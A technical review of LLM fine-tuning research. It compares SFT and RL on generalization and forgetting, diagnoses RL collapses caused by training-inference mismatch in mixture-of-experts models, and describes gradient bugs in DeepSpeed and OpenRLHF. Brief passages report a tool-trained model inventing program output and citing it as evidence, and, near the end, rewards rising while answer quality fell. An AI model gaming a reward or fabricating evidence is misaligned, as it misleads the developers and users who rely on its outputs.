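They picked the peak using the changed-rule test itself, so part of its score is luck. On 234 games, a score near 17% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If 16 equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about four points better than it really is. The actual overestimate is smaller because all the checkpoints play the same games, but scores still fluctuate, with Llama solving 41 games at checkpoint 140 and 35 at checkpoint 150. Choosing the peak on half of the games and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

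In the Qwen experiment, the best of 16 SFT checkpoints and the best of 16 models after RL each solved 46 of the 234 changed-rule games. But under the training rule, the RL model solved 48% of games and the SFT checkpoint only 20%, so most teams would much rather have the RL model.

On the general benchmarks, the scores that Jin and colleagues label as the OOD maximum are those of the model before any fine-tuning. These results therefore show ordinary catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages older skills, and don't test whether RL can beat the best SFT checkpoint.

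One set of results supports their claim better. They compared an early SFT checkpoint, the end of SFT and the end of RL on five other benchmarks for each of their two models. In these ten comparisons, the model after RL scored higher than the early checkpoint once, tied with it four times and scored lower five times. They apparently chose the early checkpoint using their own tasks, so the choice shouldn't have favoured a checkpoint that happened to do well on these benchmarks. However, the early checkpoint had much less training, so it had less opportunity to lose skills.

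Outside these experiments, RL can do better than any SFT checkpoint. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to click on the right part of a screenshot. They trained it on images from an imitation of Windows 11 and tested it on three benchmarks of real screenshots. The base model averaged 60.9% and the best SFT checkpoint 60.8%. RL reached 64.3% when it started from SFT step 100 and 63.1% from step 900. They chose the best checkpoint by test score for both SFT and RL, so the selection doesn't explain the difference.

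Training logs from Li Chen and colleagues also fit the argument about mixed rewards. They used a second kind of SFT, in which the model imitates a larger model's correct clicks. Throughout RL, late checkpoints from this training produced more groups with identical rewards than early ones did. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out other causes, such as the distance from the base model.

In biology, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports OOD gains when RL started from the strongest SFT checkpoints. On DNA tasks, OOD accuracy rose by about five points during RL, mostly in the first few passes. The limit that Jin and colleagues describe may therefore be specific to their tasks and training setup.

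### Singular vectors

To find out what changes inside the model, Jin and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the matrix's input, the columns of U are directions in its output, and the singular values in Σ are the factors by which the matrix scales each input direction when mapping it to an output direction. Fine-tuning barely changed the singular values, by at most about 0.005, but it rotated the directions.

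They then put parts of an earlier checkpoint back into a later one. Restoring the old singular values barely changed either score. Restoring the old directions had a large effect, especially on Llama, where it brought back changed-rule accuracy and reduced accuracy under the training rule.

Much of this result follows from the algebra, so it is weaker evidence that rotation causes the forgetting than it may seem. U, Σ and V together make up the whole matrix. If Σ has hardly changed, putting back the old U and V restores almost exactly the old weights, and with them the old behavior.

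Restoring the directions in only the first ten and last five layers recovered changed-rule accuracy in Llama but had much less effect in Qwen. Jin and colleagues could not distinguish SFT's rotations from RL's in the matrix they compared. RL also moved the model's internal representations slightly further from those of the best early checkpoint. RL therefore doesn't seem to restore the skill by reversing the SFT updates.

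A better test is to limit rotation during SFT and see whether the model forgets less. Jin and colleagues tried this by removing the part of each update that acts on the leading directions. Changed-rule accuracy was higher at 9 of 12 checkpoints, but the average gain across all 12 was only 1.6 points.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* adds a penalty for changes among the 768 leading directions, which takes 6% more GPU time. After RL, the three models had OOD averages 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than with standard SFT, and higher maths scores. These gains make the method worth trying, although it didn't restore instruction following. The 7B model finished at 54.1 on IFEval, ten points below the starting model.

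### Whether SFT has to cause this

Chu and colleagues suggested that memorization is part of how SFT works. They also tried SFT on more varied game records, including mistakes and checker messages, and the score under the changed rule still fell. But the rule apparently never varied in those records.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the fixed prompt. They gave an SFT-trained Llama-3.1-8B prompts with a changed rule but scored its answers by the training rule. It succeeded 68% of the time, almost as often as in normal games (71%), so it could still play but was ignoring the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B didn't show this pattern in the card game but did in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

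They then varied two features of the SFT data: whether the rule changed from one example to the next, and whether the answers included step-by-step reasoning. These are success rates with J, Q and K as 11, 12 and 13:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 6% | 0% |
| Answers only, several rules | 7% | 6% |
| Reasoning, one rule | 86% | 86% |
| Reasoning, several rules | 89% | 89% |
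| Ten steps of SFT on reasoning, then RL | 80% | 76% |

Varying the rule taught the models to read it. When J, Q and K all counted as 5, Llama's success rate rose from 0% to 64%. Varying the rule hardly helped when the cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, because the models also had to calculate with numbers they hadn't seen in training. Jin and colleagues' test requires both reading the rule and calculating with unfamiliar numbers, so a low score doesn't show which one caused the failure.

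SFT on reasoning did better than RL here, but RL contributed to that result. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same game. They also used these tests to choose the best checkpoint for each method. Still, better SFT data got models to solve nearly 90% of changed-rule games, whereas the SFT and RL models that Jin and colleagues compared in the earlier dispute solved at most about 20%.

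### Why on-policy data cause less forgetting

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model during training, as in RL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on a larger model's answers with GRPO, starting both from the same instruction-tuned model. The gain is the improvement on the training task, in points. The drop is the average loss on other tasks, also in points, so a negative drop means that performance on them improved.

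| Model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
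| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

Chen and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the difference. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare rewards with a baseline, learned less but also forgot little. The third possible reason was the source of the training answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, training on them matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This is a practical way for a team with an automatic checker to reduce forgetting during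 SFT.

They offer a theoretical explanation based on KL divergence. If π* is the ideal policy, SFT minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), while RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ π*). The SFT objective penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in the target data, so the model spreads probability widely. The RL objective penalizes the model for producing answers that are unlikely under π*, so the model can concentrate on one good kind of answer. This would seem to make forgetting more likely with RL.

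A simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task shows why RL might not cause more forgetting than SFT. If the model is a single curve that has to move from old to new, RL's objective does cause slightly more forgetting, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64 for SFT's. If the model already has two curves, RL's objective moves only the one nearer the new task and leaves the other almost unchanged, while SFT's takes probability from the old one and loses 0.12. Real models probably resemble the second case more, but a one-dimensional simulation can't establish that.

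Bansal and colleagues found a similar difference in their small pretrained models. SFT lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL applied directly to the base model left it about the same.

RL alone can still do serious damage. When Jin and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B for 400 steps without SFT, its maths scores rose, but its score on the safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2. Guessing among GPQA's four options would be expected to score 25%, well above 15.2, so part of that fall may come from answers the grader couldn't read.

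Chen and colleagues also ran SFT and RL separately, so their results explain why RL adds little new damage but not how it restores a skill that SFT has weakened.

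## A tool-using model that collapsed in RL despite a higher SFT score

In most of the cases so far, a badly chosen SFT checkpoint led to smaller gains from RL or the loss of a skill, but it can also make RL training collapse. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started RL from three SFT checkpoints of one model, and training collapsed for two of them. One of those two had a higher pass@1 than the checkpoint that worked.

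The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which already reasoned at length in text. Cheng and colleagues wanted it to run Python code partway through its reasoning, for example to try small cases or search through combinations. When they only gave it access to Python, it made almost no calls, and its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, fell from 66% to 58%.

They therefore ran SFT on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that writes short pieces of code and reuses earlier results. They then ran RL on 4,325 olympiad-level problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model earned no reward just for calling Python.

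### Three phases of SFT

In the first phase, the model learned the format of a tool call. It called Python much more often, but its scores fell and more of its answers hit the length limit. In one example, an early checkpoint imported a library, called a tool under a name that didn't exist, got an error and imported the library again. It repeated this for more than 80 calls, then listed the same cases in text until it ran out of tokens.

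In the second phase, the number of calls levelled off and the results became more useful. Pass@1 and pass@8 both rose, so the model was solving new problems and solving familiar ones more reliably.

In the third phase, the model increasingly copied accidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length. Cheng and colleagues describe performance as levelling off or declining, although pass@1 was still higher at epoch 16 than at epoch 8. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and answer length rather than by training loss. A 4-billion-parameter model went through similar phases on the same data but was more prone to long, unfinished answers. They trained the 4B model for 12 epochs before RL and the 30B model for eight.

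### The two collapses

Cheng and colleagues ran RL from epochs 1, 8 and 16, one from each phase. Only the run from epoch 8 avoided collapse.

At epoch 1, the model called Python often but could not use it effectively, and the paper argues that RL amplified its bad habits. This is plausible because rewarding a response for its correct answer makes everything in that response more likely, including any pointless calls.

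The collapse at epoch 16 is harder to explain, since the model used Python well and had the higher pass@1. Cheng and colleagues compared the probabilities that the sampling and training software gave to the same tokens, and found that this training–inference mismatch was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8.

They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the teacher. They also note that the model doesn't write the text that Python returns. Continuing from this text makes the model more likely to produce tokens with extremely low probabilities, which cause the most trouble when the two programs disagree.

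### Why one token gets two probabilities

An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts quickly. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then processes the same tokens to compute the update. Both load the same weights, but their results differ for several reasons:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 if every sum is rounded, because the format has no 257. But 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.
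2. The engines add numbers in different orders. One generates an answer token by token, while the other processes the whole answer at once, and they often use different GPU routines. Changing the number of answers in a batch can also change the order.
3. The small differences pass through many layers and change the logits, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities.
4. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference can also change which parts of the model run. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, rounding can decide which one the router picks.

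Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with the same design as the one Cheng and colleagues trained. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the training and inference engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. Tokens whose probabilities differed between the engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in Qwen3-8B.

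### How the mismatch biases RL

Let μ be the policy as the inference engine computes it, and π the policy as the training engine computes it. For an answer y with advantage A, the update should follow

E over y from π of A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. But the rollouts come from μ, so the update actually follows

E over y from μ of A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

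The developers may believe they are training on-policy, but the data come from a slightly different policy.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a model that handles text, images and audio, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as low as 0.01 in the training engine. Suppose the model reaches such a point 1,000 times. The inference engine produces the token about 400 times, while the training engine's policy would produce it about 10 times. The update therefore counts it 40 times too often. Importance sampling, which PEAR uses during SFT, corrects this by multiplying each occurrence by

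π/μ = 0.01/0.4 = 0.025

so that 400 occurrences count as 10. In the LongCat-Next runs, the other tokens in the same answer differed by only about 0.001 on average, but one or a few extreme tokens were often enough to trigger a collapse.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exact formula that shows why unlikely tokens are more vulnerable. If p is the training engine's probability for a token, then

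π/μ = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Here is what happens when the training engine gives a token twice the odds that the inference engine does, so exp(ε) = 2:

| Training engine | Inference engine | Ratio π/μ | Gradient on the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

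The same disagreement barely changes the ratio for a likely token but almost doubles it for an unlikely one. The table is a fair comparison because the typical size of ε hardly depended on the token's probability in their measurements. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, had already proved a bound on the mismatch that grows in proportion to 1 − p.

The last column gives the derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit, which is 1 − p, so unlikely tokens produce larger updates. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that this gives them a disproportionate influence on training. The tokens with the largest errors in their ratios therefore also change the model most.

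Importance sampling would remove the bias at each token, but a few very large ratios can make the update very noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues analyzed a mixture-of-experts model after RL and found that the bound on the error was more than 20 times as large with exact correction as without it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) helped popularize importance sampling for this problem. Developers now usually cap the ratio, which leaves some bias but reduces the noise.

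### On-policy updates and routing replay

Cheng and colleagues found that training stability depended heavily on the number of updates per batch of rollouts. When they split each batch into four parts and updated the model after each part, training quickly collapsed. By the fourth update, the model was training on answers generated by an earlier version of itself. Making one update per batch stabilised training.

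They improved the final score further with rollout routing replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token in each layer. The training engine then uses the same experts but still calculates how much weight to give each one, so the router can keep learning. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, this halved the KL divergence between the engines, bringing it close to the level of the model without a router, and slowed training by only 3.45%. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls the method the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping RL stable.

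The two fixes overlap. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that a token's experts can change because the engines differ or because the weights have changed since the rollout, and that these effects are entangled. Replay also introduces bias. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that replay computes gradients for the recorded experts, even when the current router would choose others.

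On-policy updates don't always prevent a collapse. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports four failed GRPO runs, some of them on-policy, that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools. Cheng and colleagues' final setup for the 30B model also capped the importance ratios and froze the router's weights, so a team that copies only their two main fixes may not get the same stability.

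### Is the mismatch a cause or a symptom?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best direct test. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a simple on-policy method, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.75 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.53. GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B showed the same contrast with three random seeds. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

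The usual KL measurement may not show that the training and inference engines disagree. In one vLLM setup, the training engine recomputed the old probabilities that GRPO uses to measure how far the policy has moved, so both sides of the comparison came from the same engine. KL stayed close to the VeXact run's for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already begun to fall.

Training can also make the mismatch worse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and saw the mismatch grow as accuracy collapsed around step 300. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small with the same engines. About 200 steps before the collapse, the average answer had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They proved that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length makes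 this limit nine times as large. Long answers with many tool calls are therefore a particular concern.

These findings are compatible, because a difference between the engines can damage the model's updates, and the damaged updates can move the model to weights where the difference is larger. But not every reduction in mismatch improves training. In *Relax* (2026), routing replay reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, while the reward curve was the same with and without it.

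The cause of the collapse from Cheng and colleagues' epoch 16 checkpoint is still unproved. They report only one RL run from each of the three checkpoints and compare the mismatch at only two of them. They also report seeing the fivefold gap during RL. If they measured it after the run had begun to fail, the failure could have caused some of the gap.

Overtraining could also have harmed RL by changing the weights. In the EvoLM experiments by Liu and colleagues, the overtrained model had low entropy and extreme changes in a small subset of its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that RL can move a model into regions where small numerical differences have large effects. If long SFT also moves a model into such regions, it could increase the mismatch and separately reduce exploration.

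Low entropy fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation less well, because a low-entropy model mostly writes likely tokens, to which the engines assign nearly the same probabilities. Their explanation therefore depends on a few very unlikely tokens, perhaps just after tool output. Aphale and Liu, who blame low entropy itself, found that their highest-scoring SFT checkpoint was the worst starting point for GRPO with all three seeds.

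A tool-using model can also collapse because it starts to confuse the special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and ends. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces collapses in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to this confusion. The model's calls became malformed, although it hadn't completely lost the ability to use the tools. Reading the failed rollouts would reveal this quickly.

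The missing experiment is to run RL from the epoch-8 and epoch-16 checkpoints with matching engines and several seeds. If the epoch-16 checkpoint then trained normally, the engine mismatch would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it still collapsed, low entropy or another effect of long SFT would be more likely. VeXact already runs on a model of this design, so the experiment is feasible.

### Lost text-only reasoning

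Tool training also caused damage that tests with Python didn't reveal. Cheng and colleagues saw this most clearly in the 4B model. These are its BeyondAIME results before RL, in percent:

| SFT data | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python | Unfinished answers without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Tool solutions only | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44 |
| Tool and text-only solutions | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19 |

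With Python, the model gained about three points after SFT on tool solutions, and almost 17 points on another competition, HMMT 2025. Without Python, it lost 20 points on BeyondAIME, a drop that testing only with Python would have missed.

In one failed attempt, the model wrote a program it couldn't run, made up the output and used it as evidence. It eventually repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times and reached the token limit without giving an answer.

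Most of the drop seems to come from unfinished answers like this one. If they all count as wrong, the model got about 61% of its finished answers right (34.1/0.56), above its original 54.3%. The finished answers were probably on easier problems, so this doesn't show that the model's reasoning was intact.

Mixing in text-only solutions recovered about three-quarters of the loss and lowered the score with Python by only half a point. For RL, Cheng and colleagues included every problem both with and without Python. The final 4B model scored 71.3% on BeyondAIME with Python and 58.5% without it, both higher than the original model's scores. On AIME 2025 without Python, however, it was still about three points below the original model.

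## Software faults in SFT found by comparing frameworks

A low SFT score can also come from a bug in the training software. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues describe two bugs in widely used open-source libraries. Together, the bugs lowered the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 5.7 points without any visible failure. Several research groups had used the weakened models as baselines in papers reporting that blending SFT with RL works better than running SFT and then RL.

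### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A full batch of examples often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so developers split it into micro-batches and add up the gradients before changing the weights. In the example on Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* page, the GPU processes eight examples at a time and adds up four sets of gradients, so each update reflects 32 examples. To save more GPU memory, developers can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, in the computer's main memory. This is called offloading in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs.

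In two of its memory-saving modes, DeepSpeed's offloading code copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to main memory. The code added up the later ones correctly on the GPU, but the optimizer never received the total. In the example above, each update would use only eight of the 32 examples.

This makes the gradient norm too small. Trainers usually divide each micro-batch's gradient by the number of micro-batches so that the sum is an average. With four micro-batches, the optimizer would therefore receive a quarter of one gradient. The norm would be a quarter of its true value if all four gradients were identical, and half if they were equally long and at right angles to one another. The small norm probably did little harm by itself, because these runs used Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size. The damage more likely came from discarding most of the examples.

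DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the bug in September 2024 while fixing an earlier error in the same routine. Someone pointed out the bug in a comment on that change, but it stayed in the code until Limozin submitted DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* in 2026.

### An average of averages

The other bug concerns the SFT loss, which should be an average over all the answer tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF, a library that uses DeepSpeed, averaged the tokens within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0:

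true mean = (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0)/1,000 = 1.1

mean of means = (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5

The error affects training as well as the log. Each token in the small mini-batch has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the large one has a weight of 1/1,800, so the former counts nine times as much in the gradient. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average the loss over their own tokens before combining the results.

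Limozin and colleagues trace this code to pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so the two averages agree. SFT answers vary in length, so the averages differ at almost every step.

Developers had known about the problem since at least October 2024, when users of Hugging Face's trainer noticed that turning gradient accumulation on or off changed the loss. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) gives the correct rule that the total loss should be divided by the total number of tokens. But other libraries had the same mistake in their own code. The RL library verl corrected it in November 2025, while OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026.

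### The effect on scores and readings

To separate the two bugs, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF with neither bug fixed, with one fixed and with both fixed, then repeated the training in verl. The score averages five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| SFT software | Score | Training loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 | Wrong level, noisy | Too low |
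| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 | Wrong level, steadier | Too low |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | Right level, noisy | Matches verl |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 | Matches verl | Matches verl |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | Reference | Reference |

The optimizer bug caused nearly all the lost points. Fixing the averaging added 0.6 to 0.8 points. With three runs, that gain is hard to distinguish from chance, but the fix clearly changed the loss curve.

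The damage also carried over into RL. Runs from a correctly trained checkpoint started with a higher reward and finished with a higher score. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used the faulty software, RL raised the maths average from 44.1 to 48.2. With working software, Limozin and colleagues raised it from 52.2 to 57.0. The gap was no smaller after RL than before, which suggests that RL did nothing to close it, although the two teams used different problems for RL, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In experiments by Misra and colleagues, RL repaired much larger SFT deficits, though on easier problems.

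The loss and gradient norm readings that revealed the bugs had looked normal because nobody knows in advance what either should be for a particular model and dataset. The norm can depend on how many machines are in use, so Limozin and colleagues ran all of the OpenRLHF comparisons on one machine. A low gradient norm looks like stable training, and some noise in the loss is unsurprising when answers differ in length. The program also computes the loss before it drops any gradients, so the logged loss still covers every example. SFT had raised the maths score of Yan and colleagues' model from 19.0 to 44.1, so the benchmark scores gave no reason to suspect a bug either.

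### Cheaper checks, and what they miss

Comparing OpenRLHF with verl revealed a fault. Turning off offloading in OpenRLHF moved the optimizer back to the GPU and made the gradient norms match verl's, which traced the fault to offloading. A team that uses offloading can therefore test it by turning it off, without installing a second framework.

Comparing two frameworks doesn't help find a bug that both have. For example, comparing OpenRLHF with verl before November 2025 could have missed the averaging error, because both libraries had it.

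Another check is to train on the same batches, split into micro-batches of two different sizes. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a separate bug from 2026, in which the GPUs averaged their gradients before adding those of the last micro-batch. The contributor trained a 64-million-parameter model twice on two GPUs, with the same seed, data order and 64 examples per update. One run processed two examples at a time on each GPU, and the other processed eight. After ten updates, the training losses differed by 0.103. Without DeepSpeed, they differed by 0.0002, which is ordinary rounding noise.

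This test would probably have exposed both bugs that Limozin and colleagues found, since each depends on how the software divides the batch. It takes very little compute, and a team could run it after every software upgrade. Upgrades need checking because another offloading bug dropped every gradient but the last when a program computed several per update in a certain way. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* fixed it and added automatic tests that compare offloaded training with ordinary training.

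None of these checks will find a poor choice of settings. For *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that Yan and colleagues used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced this in verl, the model scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 at the higher learning rate and smaller batch size. The 5.5-point difference is about as large as the combined effect of both bugs, and two correct frameworks would both have produced the low score.

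### What blended methods do

Yan et al. and Fu et al. each proposed a way to combine SFT and RL in a single stage. LUFFY, Yan et al.'s method, puts one solution by DeepSeek-R1 into each GRPO group alongside seven of the model's own rollouts. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is still 1/8, so the R1 solution gets an advantage of 7/8 (LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation) and the model learns to imitate it. Once the model can solve the problem, the R1 solution's advantage shrinks, and the model's own correct answers get the same advantage.

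Without modification, this update would be proportional to π, the probability that the model gives each of R1's tokens, so the model would hardly learn the low-probability tokens. LUFFY replaces the weight π with 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². A token with probability 0.01 then has a weight of 0.083 instead of 0.01, and one with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.9.

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, applies SFT and RL losses at every step and gives SFT less weight when the model's entropy is high. Three others appear in the comparison:

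- ReLIFT collects problems that the model always fails and interrupts RL for a round of SFT on them.
- HPT makes the same switch problem by problem.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.

These methods run in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the SFT baselines. Limozin and colleagues report that the baselines for LUFFY and ReLIFT came from affected libraries and that Prefix-RFT took its baselines from the LUFFY paper, but they couldn't confirm the exact SFT setup for ReLIFT or HPT.

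The bugs may not fully explain why the LUFFY baseline is weak. On the six benchmarks in the bug comparison, Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores average 44.4, almost four points below Limozin and colleagues' run with both bugs. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues used more micro-batches, which would make the optimizer drop a larger share of the examples.

### The corrected comparison

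All the models below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were trained on roughly the same 46,000 maths problems with R1 solutions. The maths score is the average of six benchmarks. The other score is the average of ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge.

| Method | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Yan and colleagues | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT then RL, Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | 44.8 |
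| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |

In maths, corrected SFT alone beats LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, and SFT followed by RL scores 3.8 points higher than SRFT. The scores for these blended methods are the published ones, which favours LUFFY because it reached only 46.3 when Limozin and colleagues ran it. A separate comparison by Ding and colleagues also favoured SFT followed by RL over blended methods.

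The correction also reverses a conclusion about forgetting. Yan and colleagues saw the score on other subjects fall from 47.5 to 44.8 when RL followed SFT, and argued that SFT teaches rigid imitation. With the corrected software, RL raised that score from 52.4 to 59.9.

SRFT still leads by 2.6 points on other subjects. About three-quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 46.4 against 40.6, a difference of roughly a dozen questions. A longer LUFFY run in the original paper scored 61.8 on other subjects, also beating the corrected sequence, entirely because of GPQA-Diamond. Blending may therefore have a real advantage on science questions, but showing this would take repeated runs.

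The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with little maths in its pretraining. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, SFT then RL scored 43.7, SFT alone 33.9, and the best blended method, HPT, 21.5. HPT's score comes from its own paper, which used a simpler prompt because earlier researchers had found that Llama couldn't follow the full one, though it could after correct SFT. The difference in prompts is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. In training, RL after SFT began with about 60% of answers correct, while the blended methods LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%. This suggests that blended methods did worse because they had to teach the model to solve the problems while RL had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

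SFT followed by RL doesn't always use less compute than a blended method. Using Limozin and colleagues' formula, I estimate that SFT plus 500 steps of RL takes about 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly twice LUFFY's 6.65 × 10¹⁹. Their short version, with 50 RL steps at five times the learning rate, is the fairer comparison. It used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations and scored 55.6 in maths, higher than every blended method.

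Yan and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that, with only 128 expert solutions, HPT did better when restricted to SFT than when it also used RL. It also reports that SRFT kept collapsing in the version included with HPT's code, which could be another software fault rather than a weakness of the method.

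Benchmark bugs also distorted a comparison in robot control research. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examined methods for speeding up models that turn images and instructions into movements. On one set of tasks, fixing the bugs raised the unaccelerated model's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

Limozin and colleagues' results undermine the published case for replacing SFT-then-RL with blended methods, but they don't show that such methods are useless. Bansal and colleagues got their best pass@32 by averaging SFT and RL updates, at least when they had one solution per problem. Nobody in this dispute has tried a blended method on a correctly trained SFT checkpoint, which would already solve many of the problems and could use expert solutions to help with the rest.

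## Rewards that rose while answers got worse

Even when the software works, RL can make a model worse if the reward poorly measures what the developers want. The run looks healthy because the reward keeps rising. This happened to researchers training vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and to OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy in vision-language models

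Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four Qwen vision-language models with SFT, RL, or one after the other. They drew on 13 existing datasets of diagrams, charts and science questions, with about 50,000 worked solutions for SFT and about 30,000 problems for RL. The reward for each answer was

r = 0.9 × (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct)

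These are average scores on four visual maths benchmarks: MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and We-Math.

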